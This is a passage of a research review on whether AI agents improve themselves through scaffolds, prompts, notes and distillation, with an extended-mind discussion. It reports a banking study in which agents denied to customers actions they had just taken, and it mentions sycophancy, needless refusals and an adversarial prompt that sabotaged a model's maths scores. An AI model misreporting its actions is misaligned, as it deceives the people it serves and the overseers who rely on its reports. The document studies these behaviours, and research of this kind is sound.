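Yudkowsky expected a closer connection than any of these. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that people are bad at programming partly because they have no sense organ for it. They see edges and faces without effort, but have to work out what a program does by abstract reasoning. He proposed giving an AI a "sensory modality for code", a subsystem that would do for programs what the visual cortex does for images. With it, even an AI of fairly low general intelligence might program better than people.

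He had described this subsystem two years earlier, in *What is a codic cortex*. It would notice small features of a program first and then larger ones, but it would not turn goals into designs. A passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex* lists what the subsystem might perceive, from a simple teaching language down to the machine code of the AI's own hardware.

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could build programs into its thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write search programs that contributed to his intuitive view of the board. Schema, the scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, did something similar by letting Claude Opus 4.8 search for a route inside a program the model had written. But the model received the result as a finished route, and its perception of the game stayed the same.

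Practice may make up for much of what people lack. Nobody is born able to read, yet fluent readers see words rather than strokes. Yudkowsky's own paper mentions a suggestion that the brain's face-recognition system also helps people acquire other fine visual skills. Experienced programmers may see some of a program's structure the way readers see words.

Language models have also acquired something like a sense for code, though nobody designed it as a separate part. Training on large amounts of code adjusts their layers to respond to its patterns, and code reaches them as tokens, like all other text. In this respect, results arrive in a form that suits the model, whereas a programmer first has to turn marks on a screen into words.

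### Reading one's own source

The AI's own code matters most to Yudkowsky's argument. He noted that people can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and that they can't observe how their brains direct attention or form memories.

If a coding agent has permission to read and edit its scaffold's files, it can inspect and change the rule that decides when to trim the context and what to keep, whereas no person can directly edit the rule by which the brain forgets. The 100 lines of mini-SWE-agent come to perhaps 1,000 tokens, which the model could read in a fifth of a second and edit in a few seconds. A scaffold of a million lines might take half an hour to read and wouldn't fit in the context window, but the model could search it like any other program.

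Most commercial models run on servers where they have no access to their own weights. An open model could load its weights in Python and change any of them in milliseconds, but it would have little basis for choosing which to change. At five tokens each, 7 billion weights would come to 35 billion tokens, which would take 81 days to read at 5,000 tokens a second, and the numbers would have no comments or variable names to explain them. Researchers can edit single facts in a network, but their methods don't work by reading the weights in order.

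The weights are the part of the system most like a brain, and the part the AI is least able to read. Yudkowsky called human culture "weakly self-improving" because the brains behind it stayed the same. He reserved "strongly self-improving" for a process whose improvements make the improver more intelligent. An agent that edits its scaffold while its weights stay fixed looks weakly self-improving if only the model counts as the improver. If the improver also includes the code that controls what the model sees and remembers, the agent has begun to change the improver, though only the part written as ordinary source code.

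## Can the same improvement be made in a prompt, a notes file or the weights?

On Yudkowsky's view, an agent that edits its scaffold but not its weights is doing a lesser kind of self-improvement. This distinction matters less when engineers can make the same improvement in either place, as they often can. For example, a lesson about how to search can be written in a prompt or a notes file, or trained into the weights. Researchers have moved such lessons from one place to another and measured how much is retained.

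### Training a prompt instead of a network

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a finished model better at a task. In a common version called GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely, with the scores as its only feedback. If two attempts out of eight are correct, training raises the probability of those two and lowers that of the other six.

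GEPA, the program that rewrote prompts in Xu and Chen's studies, revises the instructions and doesn't touch the weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe its loop:

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds a single simple one, and runs the model with it on a few tasks.
2. It collects the model's reasoning and tool calls, the scores, and any text that explains the scores, such as a compiler's error message.
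3. A language model reads all of this, works out what went wrong, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. The program reruns the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score rises, it adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on a larger set of tasks.

A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck. GEPA therefore keeps prompts that do best on at least one task, and more often chooses to revise those that do best on many.

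One of the systems tested with GEPA answers questions that need two searches. The original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA expanded it into detailed advice with examples. The new prompt includes an instruction to search for the wider region if the question is about that region and the first search found the population of a small parish in it.

The table compares the two methods on the small model Qwen3-8B.

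| Test | Task | Original prompt | GRPO (changes weights) | GEPA (changes prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
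| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each test, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts is based on IFBench, and only on the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best prompt there.

GEPA gained most where the model could already do the work but lacked information about what the task required, such as how to phrase a second search. Training the weights did better on AIME, where practice helps more than advice, though the test has only 30 problems.

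GRPO might have caught up with more training, since some projects use hundreds of thousands of attempts. GEPA also used error messages while GRPO used only scores, so the difference in results may come partly from the extra information rather than from where the lessons were stored. Even so, a page of text improved performance on these tasks as much as a substantial amount of training did.

### Learning by taking notes

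GEPA finishes improving a prompt before anyone uses it, but other systems learn during use. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had models keep a page of notes as they worked through a test, without telling them which answers were right. One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles on its own, 19% with similar instructions but an empty page, and 99% with notes. Early on, it had written a Python program that tries every combination, which it saved and reused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done the same but kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%.

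On some other tests, the notes account for less of the improvement. Claude's score on five years of AIME problems rose from 6.7% to 40.6%, but the instructions alone, with an empty page, raised it to 30.1%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse on AIME 2024 with notes than without. Suzgun and colleagues think that small models produce too few correct solutions to fill the page with good advice. Models also damaged their notes when updating them. Some deleted earlier content by writing that it was preserved instead of copying it out.

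*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case of this. A model whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens condensed them to 122 at the next update. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

Their system, ACE, avoids this by never rewriting the whole file. It keeps a list of separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or misled. One copy of the model does the task, a second looks for lessons in the result, and a third drafts new items, which ordinary code merges into the list. On AppWorld, a test involving everyday apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%.

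ACE depends on good feedback. On AppWorld, failing code produces an error, and ACE reached 57.2% even without the correct answers. Labelling terms in financial reports gives no such signal, and accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned during the test without the answers.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that seems to work with poorer feedback. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, writes short lessons from both successes and failures, and stores them for a search program to retrieve later. These judgments were right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing test, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%. Across WebArena, the notes raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

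### Moving the notes into the weights

All of these gains are lost if someone deletes the text. Context distillation tries to make them permanent by training a model to behave without the text as it does with it. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), Askell and colleagues developed the first version in 2021, which trained a fixed set of instructions into a model.

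Take the coding agent's note that the calendar project's tests pass only when the clock is set to London time. An engineer could distil it as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model. The teacher gets the note and its weights stay fixed. The student doesn't get the note.
2. Give the student a task from the project and let it write an answer.
3. At every token of that answer, compare the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which has the same task, the same answer so far, and the note.
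4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference, and repeat with other tasks.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, measure the difference at one position by

D = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens *v*, *p* is the student's probability and *q* is the teacher's. The loss for an answer of *T* tokens is the average

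L = (D₁ + D₂ + ... + D_T) / T

and training lowers the average of L over many tasks. Suppose that where the answer sets the clock, the student gives "UTC" a probability of 90% and "London" 10%, while the teacher has them the other way round. Then D = 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. If training raises the student's probability for "London" to 80%, D falls to 0.04. It reaches zero when the two agree.

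*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) used an earlier version that trained the student on the teacher's answers. A student trained on its own answers also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

Ye and colleagues used this method to distil notes that models had written about their own attempts at mathematics problems and two puzzle games. They tested many sets of notes and distilled the best.

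| Model | Task | No notes | Notes in the prompt | Notes distilled into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |

The distilled notes worked better than the originals. It isn't obvious why, since the student had only the teacher to imitate. Thousands of tokens of notes may distract the model from the problem. This loss may also push the student towards the teacher's most likely tokens, which could make its answers less erratic. Scores on an unrelated test of following instructions fell by only about half a point.

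Other attempts lost more. Snell, Klein and Zhong distilled task descriptions with examples into a model with 11 billion parameters. The teacher scored 43.4, and the student rose from 9.0 to 34.7, so distillation preserved about three quarters of the gain.

A distilled lesson can also be narrower than the original. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues trained a student to do a different task for each number in its prompt. It appeared to learn this, with 68% accuracy. But when they gave it the wrong number, it still did the task usually paired with the input, with 61% accuracy. It had mostly learned to recognise the inputs and ignore the numbers. Mixing the inputs during training cut the 61% to 16%.

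*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that even after a context has been successfully distilled into a model's weights, giving the model that context again can lower its performance. The paper proposes adding a term to the loss to prevent this.

Distillation is also slow, because each new text needs its own training run. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) try to avoid this by training a system that converts a new text into a form the model can use directly. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, that form is a change to the model's weights.

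### Habits that began as prompts

Developers have moved some scaffold methods into training on a much larger scale. Written reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on those of its own written solutions that led to correct answers. Developers trained later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and leaves the model to find reasoning that produces them.

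Suzgun and colleagues later tried the original trick of asking for step-by-step reasoning. They found no gain in preliminary trials, presumably because their models already reasoned that way by default.

However, only the habit has moved into the weights. The reasoning itself is still text in the context, and it can take many tokens. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and its more thorough Deep Think mode used 138,000. Snell and colleagues tried to move the steps into the weights as well, by training a student model to answer 8-digit additions without writing out the working. The student learned to do this, but the approach can't work for every problem because a model has a fixed number of layers.

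The habit of using a tool can likewise be written in a note or trained into the weights. GPT-4o needed a reminder in its notes to use Python for the Game of 24. Reinforcement learning can teach the same habit by making attempts that run code and reach the right answer more likely. Lin and Xu trained their model to use Python this way, and Jin and colleagues did the same for search. After training, the habit is in the weights, but the interpreter or search index is still outside them.

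A developer could go further and train a model inside the scaffold it will ship with, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect Anthropic does with Claude Code. They warn that such a model might work less well in other companies' scaffolds. It would also be hard to attribute the gain to either the model or the scaffold, since neither would do as well without the other.

### What depends on the location

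| | Prompt | Notes file | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts used to find the gain | 1,434 (GEPA on AppWorld) | 357 (ACE on AppWorld) | 24,000 (GRPO on each of six other tests) |
| When it takes effect | At the next call | Usually at the next task | After a training run |
| Extra cost of each later use | Tokens for the whole prompt | Tokens for the notes that the scaffold includes | None |
| Capacity | The context window, shared with the task | The disk, though the model gets only what fits in the window | Large, but new training can disturb old abilities |
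| Moving it to another model | Copy the text | Copy the text | Usually train again |

Long prompts cost less than their length suggests. Learned contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), but servers can reuse their earlier work on text that stays the same. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that this reuse cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6%.

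Text is easy to copy, but its value depends on the model that reads it. Prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But Ye and colleagues found that smaller models did worse when a large model's notes were placed in their prompts. The smaller models improved when a large model with the notes acted as their teacher, so in this case the content of the notes transferred better through the weights than as text.

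There is less evidence about new kinds of task. Dynamic Cheatsheet helps most when the problems in a test resemble one another, as in the Game of 24. ReasoningBank improved results on WebArena tasks that span several websites, but there are only 29 of these, and each model solved just one or two more with it.

Bad text can also impair abilities stored in the weights. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that lower a model's score. Adding a few remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, with no change to the weights. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

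### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

If training keeps teaching models to do what scaffolds do for them, better models should need scaffolds less. Some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 5 solves nearly all of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold, and Dynamic Cheatsheet gave the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1 little or no consistent gain.

A gain can look smaller just because a better model has fewer failures to fix. The table shows ReasoningBank's results for two Gemini models and adds the share of failures that the notes removed.

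| Test | Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 points | 14% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 points | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 4.6 points | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 3.4 points | 7% |

The stronger model gained fewer points on both tests, but both models reduced their failures by about the same proportion. The models belong to one generation, so this comparison doesn't show a trend over time, but it does show how a trend measured in points could mislead.

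But stronger models can also gain a lot, sometimes more than weaker ones. GPT-4o gained far more from notes than GPT-4o-mini, and GEPA helped GPT-4.1 Mini more than the weaker Qwen3-8B. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with a scaffold that repeatedly checks and revises its answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task, so much of that gain may come from extra computation. GPT-6 Astra, though much stronger than its predecessor, still gained a lot from the Provider Adapter on ARC-AGI-3.

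The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. On an old test, models improve until a scaffold has little left to add. Researchers then write a new test that current models fail, so scaffolds again have plenty of room to help. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show a trend, though they expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so.

A shrinking gain from a scaffold also doesn't prove that the improvement has moved into the weights. Chollet and colleagues expect general methods like Poetiq's to move behind the developers' APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs call a model. A developer could do this by training the model or by running the same loop on its own servers. Customers would no longer need their own scaffold in either case, but if the developer ran the loop, they would still be using the developer's scaffold.

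### Does it matter where a gain began?

Some gains can evidently move from text to weights, which suggests an argument against treating the weights as the boundary of an AI's mind. Suppose a model solves certain problems with notes in its prompt and, after distillation, solves them in the same way without the notes. If distillation gave the model a better mind, it seems arbitrary to say that the notes gave it only a better tool, because the two cases differ only in where the lesson is stored.

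The argument proves less than it seems to. If a student memorises a formula sheet, the formulas become part of what the student knows, but that doesn't mean the sheet was part of the student's mind while it lay on the desk. Similarly, moving a lesson from a prompt or notes file into the weights shows that it can become part of an AI's mind, but leaves open whether it was part of that mind before.

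The premise that nothing is lost is also rarely true. Snell and colleagues' student kept three quarters of the gain in one experiment and learned a shortcut in another. Ye and colleagues' students did better than the notes on the tests the notes were about, and slightly worse elsewhere. Two models with the same score on one test may still behave differently on others. Some gains can't be moved at all, such as a Python program's ability to carry out a million swaps without a mistake.

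These objections still allow the weaker conclusion that we can infer little about a gain's effect on *k* from where it began. If a lesson about designing experiments makes an agent better at improving its scaffold, it does so whether it is stored in a notes file or in the weights, provided the agent uses it equally well in both.

Where an improvement is stored can still affect how much room is left for later ones. Notes compete with the task for space in the context window, so an agent that only takes notes eventually has to drop some or retrieve a few at a time. Distillation frees that space by training what the notes teach into the weights. Snell and colleagues used it to teach a model more examples than its window could hold, and performance kept improving as they added more. They also describe a variant by Choi and colleagues in which the student becomes the teacher for the next round.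 An agent built this way could take notes, distill them into its weights and start again with an empty file, though any shortcut the student learned in one round would pass to the next.

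## Do philosophers' tests for an extended mind apply to an AI's tools and memory?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers claimed that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Philosophers have debated that claim since, and whether an AI's notes file is part of its mind is a similar question.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape in imagination takes about a second, while pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking, and they argue that the button's work should count too. Under what is now known as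 the parity principle, if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

The better-known example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does the same job for him as memory does for her. If the entry gave 51st Street instead, Otto would go there, even if nothing inside his brain had been different before he read it.

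They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. Constant use: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he reads there.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial. They are less sure of the fourth, because people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Clark and Chalmers do not require a fast connection, so differences in speed between typists and models matter little here.

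### Is the notebook only a tool?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?", and have Clark answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse him of inferring that an object is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts closely with one. The nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle but are not part of it.

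Adams and Aizawa argue that whether an object is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve meanings that don't come from convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something because English speakers agree on what they mean, whereas nobody had to agree on the meaning of a pattern of activity in his brain. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that a mind could in principle extend into the world, and deny only that any actually does.

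Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that the two sides had largely misunderstood each other. The argument about Otto relies on both close interaction and the claim that the notebook does the job of a memory, which a pencil doesn't do for the mathematician. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the argument is a fallacy, but they think the charge raises a good question about when a whole system thinks. They suggest that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means.

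In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Rupert takes Clark and Chalmers to mean that pieces of the environment are literally parts of a person's thinking. He prefers the more modest view that people depend heavily on tools that remain outside their minds. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he looks it up because he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers had anticipated this explanation and called it needlessly complicated, since the same extra step would appear in the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. Their reply is fair for someone who depends on a notebook as much as Otto does, but not for someone who checks a map twice a year.

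Another worry is that the mind would spread without limit, taking in phone books and the whole internet. The four conditions are supposed to prevent this, and Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of them for most people. But they doubt the fourth condition, and without it, someone who always carries a phone and trusts whatever it shows might already believe millions of facts they have never seen.

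### Can an AI be Otto?

Most work on language models and the extended mind is about whether a chatbot extends its human user's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), for example, argues that a well-used model fails Otto's conditions because people should check its output. Little work treats the AI itself as the thing extended.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) give the most detailed philosophical treatment in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built a system called Digital Andy from GPT-3.5 and a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in all. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database, puts the closest passages into the prompt and calls the model. The database looks like Otto's notebook, but they found two problems with the comparison.

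The model already knew much of what was in the database. When asked who Otto was, it described the Germanic origins of the name, but when the system prompt told it to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly without a search. Smart and colleagues think this overlap doesn't matter as long as the model uses the retrieved text. Someone who could multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still do it on paper, and the paper then serves the same purpose as it would for anyone else.

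The more serious problem is that the app runs the search, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. Processing in Digital Andy starts and ends with the app, so one could equally call the model an extension of the app. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though they disagree among themselves about how much this problem matters. The problem doesn't arise for models that choose when to search, such as those in ordinary coding agents, and Smart and colleagues leave open whether those models form extended systems.

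Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn the first two conditions into a time budget. Suppose a step of reasoning takes *r* seconds, a lookup takes *c* seconds, and lookups may use at most a share β of the total time. With *f* lookups per step, that share is *fc*/(*r* + *fc*). Setting it equal to β gives

f = (β / (1 − β)) · (r / c)

If β is 10% and a step takes one second, an agent has time for about 950 lookups per step in a store on the same machine, but only 0.36 in a cloud database. In one experiment, an agent had a fixed amount of time to look up whether it had already taken an action. It repeated none of 12 actions with the local store, but 7.2 on average with a delay of 110 milliseconds. The time limit largely explains this result, because a single lookup with that delay took longer than the time allowed.

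Speed alone was not enough. In another of their experiments, agents saved up to 17 notes in a fast store but read it only once per run, whereas Otto consults his notebook regularly. Khan and Lipizzi think that a fast store becomes part of an agent's working memory only if the loop makes the agent consult it, for instance through scaffold code that checks the store before every action. So they count a lookup that the scaffold runs automatically in favour of extension, while Smart and colleagues count it against. The two groups disagree because Smart and colleagues take the AI to be the model, while Khan and Lipizzi take it to be the whole agent.

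### Five components, four conditions

The table applies Otto's conditions to five things that commonly surround a model.

| Component | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, in every call | Yes | Mostly | No, a developer usually wrote it |
| Memory store | Depends on the scaffold | Yes, if the scaffold loads or searches it | Usually | Yes, if the model wrote the note |
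| Search engine | Only for some tasks | Usually, though searches can miss | Risky | No |
| Code interpreter | Only for some tasks | Yes | Usually | Hardly applies, because each result is new |
| Second model | Depends on the scaffold | Yes, but slower | Depends on its job | No |

The system prompt best meets the three conditions that Clark and Chalmers consider crucial, yet it seems least like a memory. It resembles an employer's instructions, which a new employee follows without having come up with them. Anyone who argues that the prompt isn't part of the AI's mind must therefore rely on the fourth condition or some other test.

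The memory store is closest to Otto's notebook. An agent that saves a note about London time and gets it back in every later session meets all four conditions. But a note can be on the disk without affecting the current session, as in Hermes. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes information in an agent's storage from information that is active when the agent makes a decision. The model also has to use what it retrieves. According to *The Library Theorem* (2026), a model with an indexed file system is "a different cognitive system" from the model alone, but only if it consults the files and doesn't fall back on what it already knows.

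A search engine fails these tests more clearly. Meeting the trust condition would be a defect, because a model that automatically accepted search results can be misled by plausible false passages about things it would otherwise get right.

Otto's conditions don't fit a code interpreter well because they concern stored beliefs. The philosopher Gertler separates the claim that outside processes can be part of thinking from the more contentious claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain. Only the first claim is at issue with Python, so the parity principle is the relevant test. If a network's own layers worked through a thousand swaps of cups, we would call that part of its thinking, and by parity we should say the same when Python does it. Adams and Aizawa could answer that Python processes information differently from the network, as they say a DVD player does compared with a brain.

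The tests are harder to apply to a second model. Clark and Chalmers accept that one partner in a very close couple could hold some of the other's beliefs. By that standard, a model that reads one page of a manual and reports the torque settings might be part of the main model's extended mind, if the main model relies on it regularly and accepts its reports without checking them. A reviewer that can block the main model's actions doesn't meet this standard, because its job is to disagree.

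### What is there to extend?

Otto is a person with or without his notebook, so it is clear what the notebook is supposed to extend. This is less clear for an AI, because "the AI" could mean the weights, one call to the model, a whole session, or the agent with its scaffold. If it means the weights, the AI is a file that does nothing until a program runs it, and even the current conversation is outside it. If it means the agent, the memory store is already part of the AI, so it doesn't extend it.

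Hardware doesn't help us decide which parts of a system belong to an AI's mind. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability, points out that one conversation may run on a shifting set of processors on several continents, and favours identifying agents by their psychological features. But those features depend on which parts of the system we include. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi until a scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

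Writers can agree about how a memory store works and still disagree about whether it is part of the system or its environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares it to a notebook that can count as part of a cognitive system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a change to the environment around the model, and remarks that a shopping list doesn't expand anyone's biological memory. Tests based on what a component does can't settle this by themselves, because we have to draw the system's boundary before we can say whether a piece of text is its memory or its input.

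An AI may also have no mind to extend, if its weights lack the kind of meaning that Adams and Aizawa require. Smart and colleagues avoid this problem by suggesting the term "extended computation". Their argument still holds with that change, but it is no longer about minds.

### When a scaffold changes conduct

People judge one another by their conduct as well as their abilities, and a scaffold can affect a model's conduct too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with no scaffold and with three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored trials. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question among several workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

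Part of that drop may come from a change in question format rather than a change in conduct, because the program that split the questions usually didn't pass the multiple-choice options on to the workers. In a separate comparison, switching from multiple choice to free answers moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, though the two formats needed different scoring methods. The effect of the splitting scaffold also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

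In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) measured actions instead of answers. Four open-weight models worked in a simulated bank with rules adapted from EU law, such as a 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. An agent could fail a case by breaking a rule or by refusing a request it should have carried out. The table shows the share of 156 cases that each combination handled correctly.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Free tool use | Rules only by search | Long customer history added | Reviewer added |
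|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

The Qwen model ranked first when it had a reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash behaved almost the same throughout. The evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others is suggestive (p = 0.07).

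Searching made the rules less available to the agent than they would be to Otto. The agent retrieved no relevant section in 111 of 624 cases, and it broke a rule in 17% of those cases, compared with 10% of the others.

The reviewer was a second call to the same model, and it cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. But it made no difference to violations of the rule on loan withdrawals, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way. An independent colleague might have caught the mistake, so in this respect the reviewer was more like a clerk rechecking their own work.

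In about a quarter of the violations, the agent denied to the customer that it had taken an action it had just taken. That fits poorly with Adams and Maher's idea of a system that takes responsibility for what it means, though people also misreport their actions.

These results support Huyut's practical recommendation that banks should test each combination of model and scaffold they plan to use, but they don't show that the scaffold is part of the AI. A human bank clerk also breaks fewer rules when a colleague checks every transaction, and nobody thinks the colleague is part of the clerk's mind.

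### Does the takeoff argument need a theory of mind?

Yudkowsky thought humans had never rewritten their own minds. Whether an agent does so when it rewrites its scaffold depends on what "mind" means. But for scaffolds, his contrast between humans and AI is hard to maintain under any meaning that is applied consistently to both.

An AI agent that improves its scaffold has improved its mind if "mind" includes things like notebooks and language, but only its tools if "mind" means just a brain or a set of weights. The same is true of humans who improve their notebooks and language. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the "intellectual explosion" in recent human evolution may owe as much to language as to changes inside the brain. Rewriting a scaffold looks unprecedented only if one uses the narrow meaning of "mind" for humans and the wide one for AI.

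Under Otto's conditions, an agent's memory might count as part of its mind while most human tools would not count as part of their users' minds, which would be a middle position. A scaffold can put a memory store into every call, whereas few people rely on any tool as Otto relies on his notebook. But language would probably meet the conditions too, and people have greatly improved it by adding writing and mathematical notation.

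The question may matter more for ethics and law. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A court also has to identify an AI agent in order to hold it liable.

Forecasting AI progress doesn't require deciding whether an AI's tools and memory are part of its mind. Two philosophers who disagree about whether an agent's new trimming rule is part of its mind should still use the same *k* if they agree on how much the rule helped the agent find further improvements. A theory of what belongs to a mind would improve their forecast only if it identified the parts with a high *k*, and Clark and Chalmers didn't design their tests to do that.

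## Can an AI improve its own scaffold, and do the gains build on each other?

To estimate *k* for scaffolds, researchers need an AI that changes its own scaffold and then uses the changed version to make the next change. They have built several such systems since 2023. In almost all of them the weights stay fixed, so any gain must come from the scaffold.

### The loop

Most of these systems run some version of this loop, given here as simplified Python:

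```
archive = [first_agent]
for i in range(80):
    parent = choose(archive)
    child = parent.modify(parent)
    child.score = test(child)
    if still_works(child):
        archive.append(child)
```

In each round, the program chooses an agent from the archive, and that agent edits a copy of its own scaffold. The program tests the copy on a set of tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works, so later rounds can build on it. Some systems have no archive and keep a change only if it raises the score.

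The line of code that creates the child agent determines whether the agent is improving itself. With `parent.modify(parent)`, the agent that makes each change is the product of earlier changes. If a programmer writes `first_agent.modify(parent)` instead, the scaffolds may still get better at their tasks, but the original, unimproved agent makes every change.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so they ran it on itself. They scored each improver by the average quality of the programs it produced.

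The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label shows whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Average results on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

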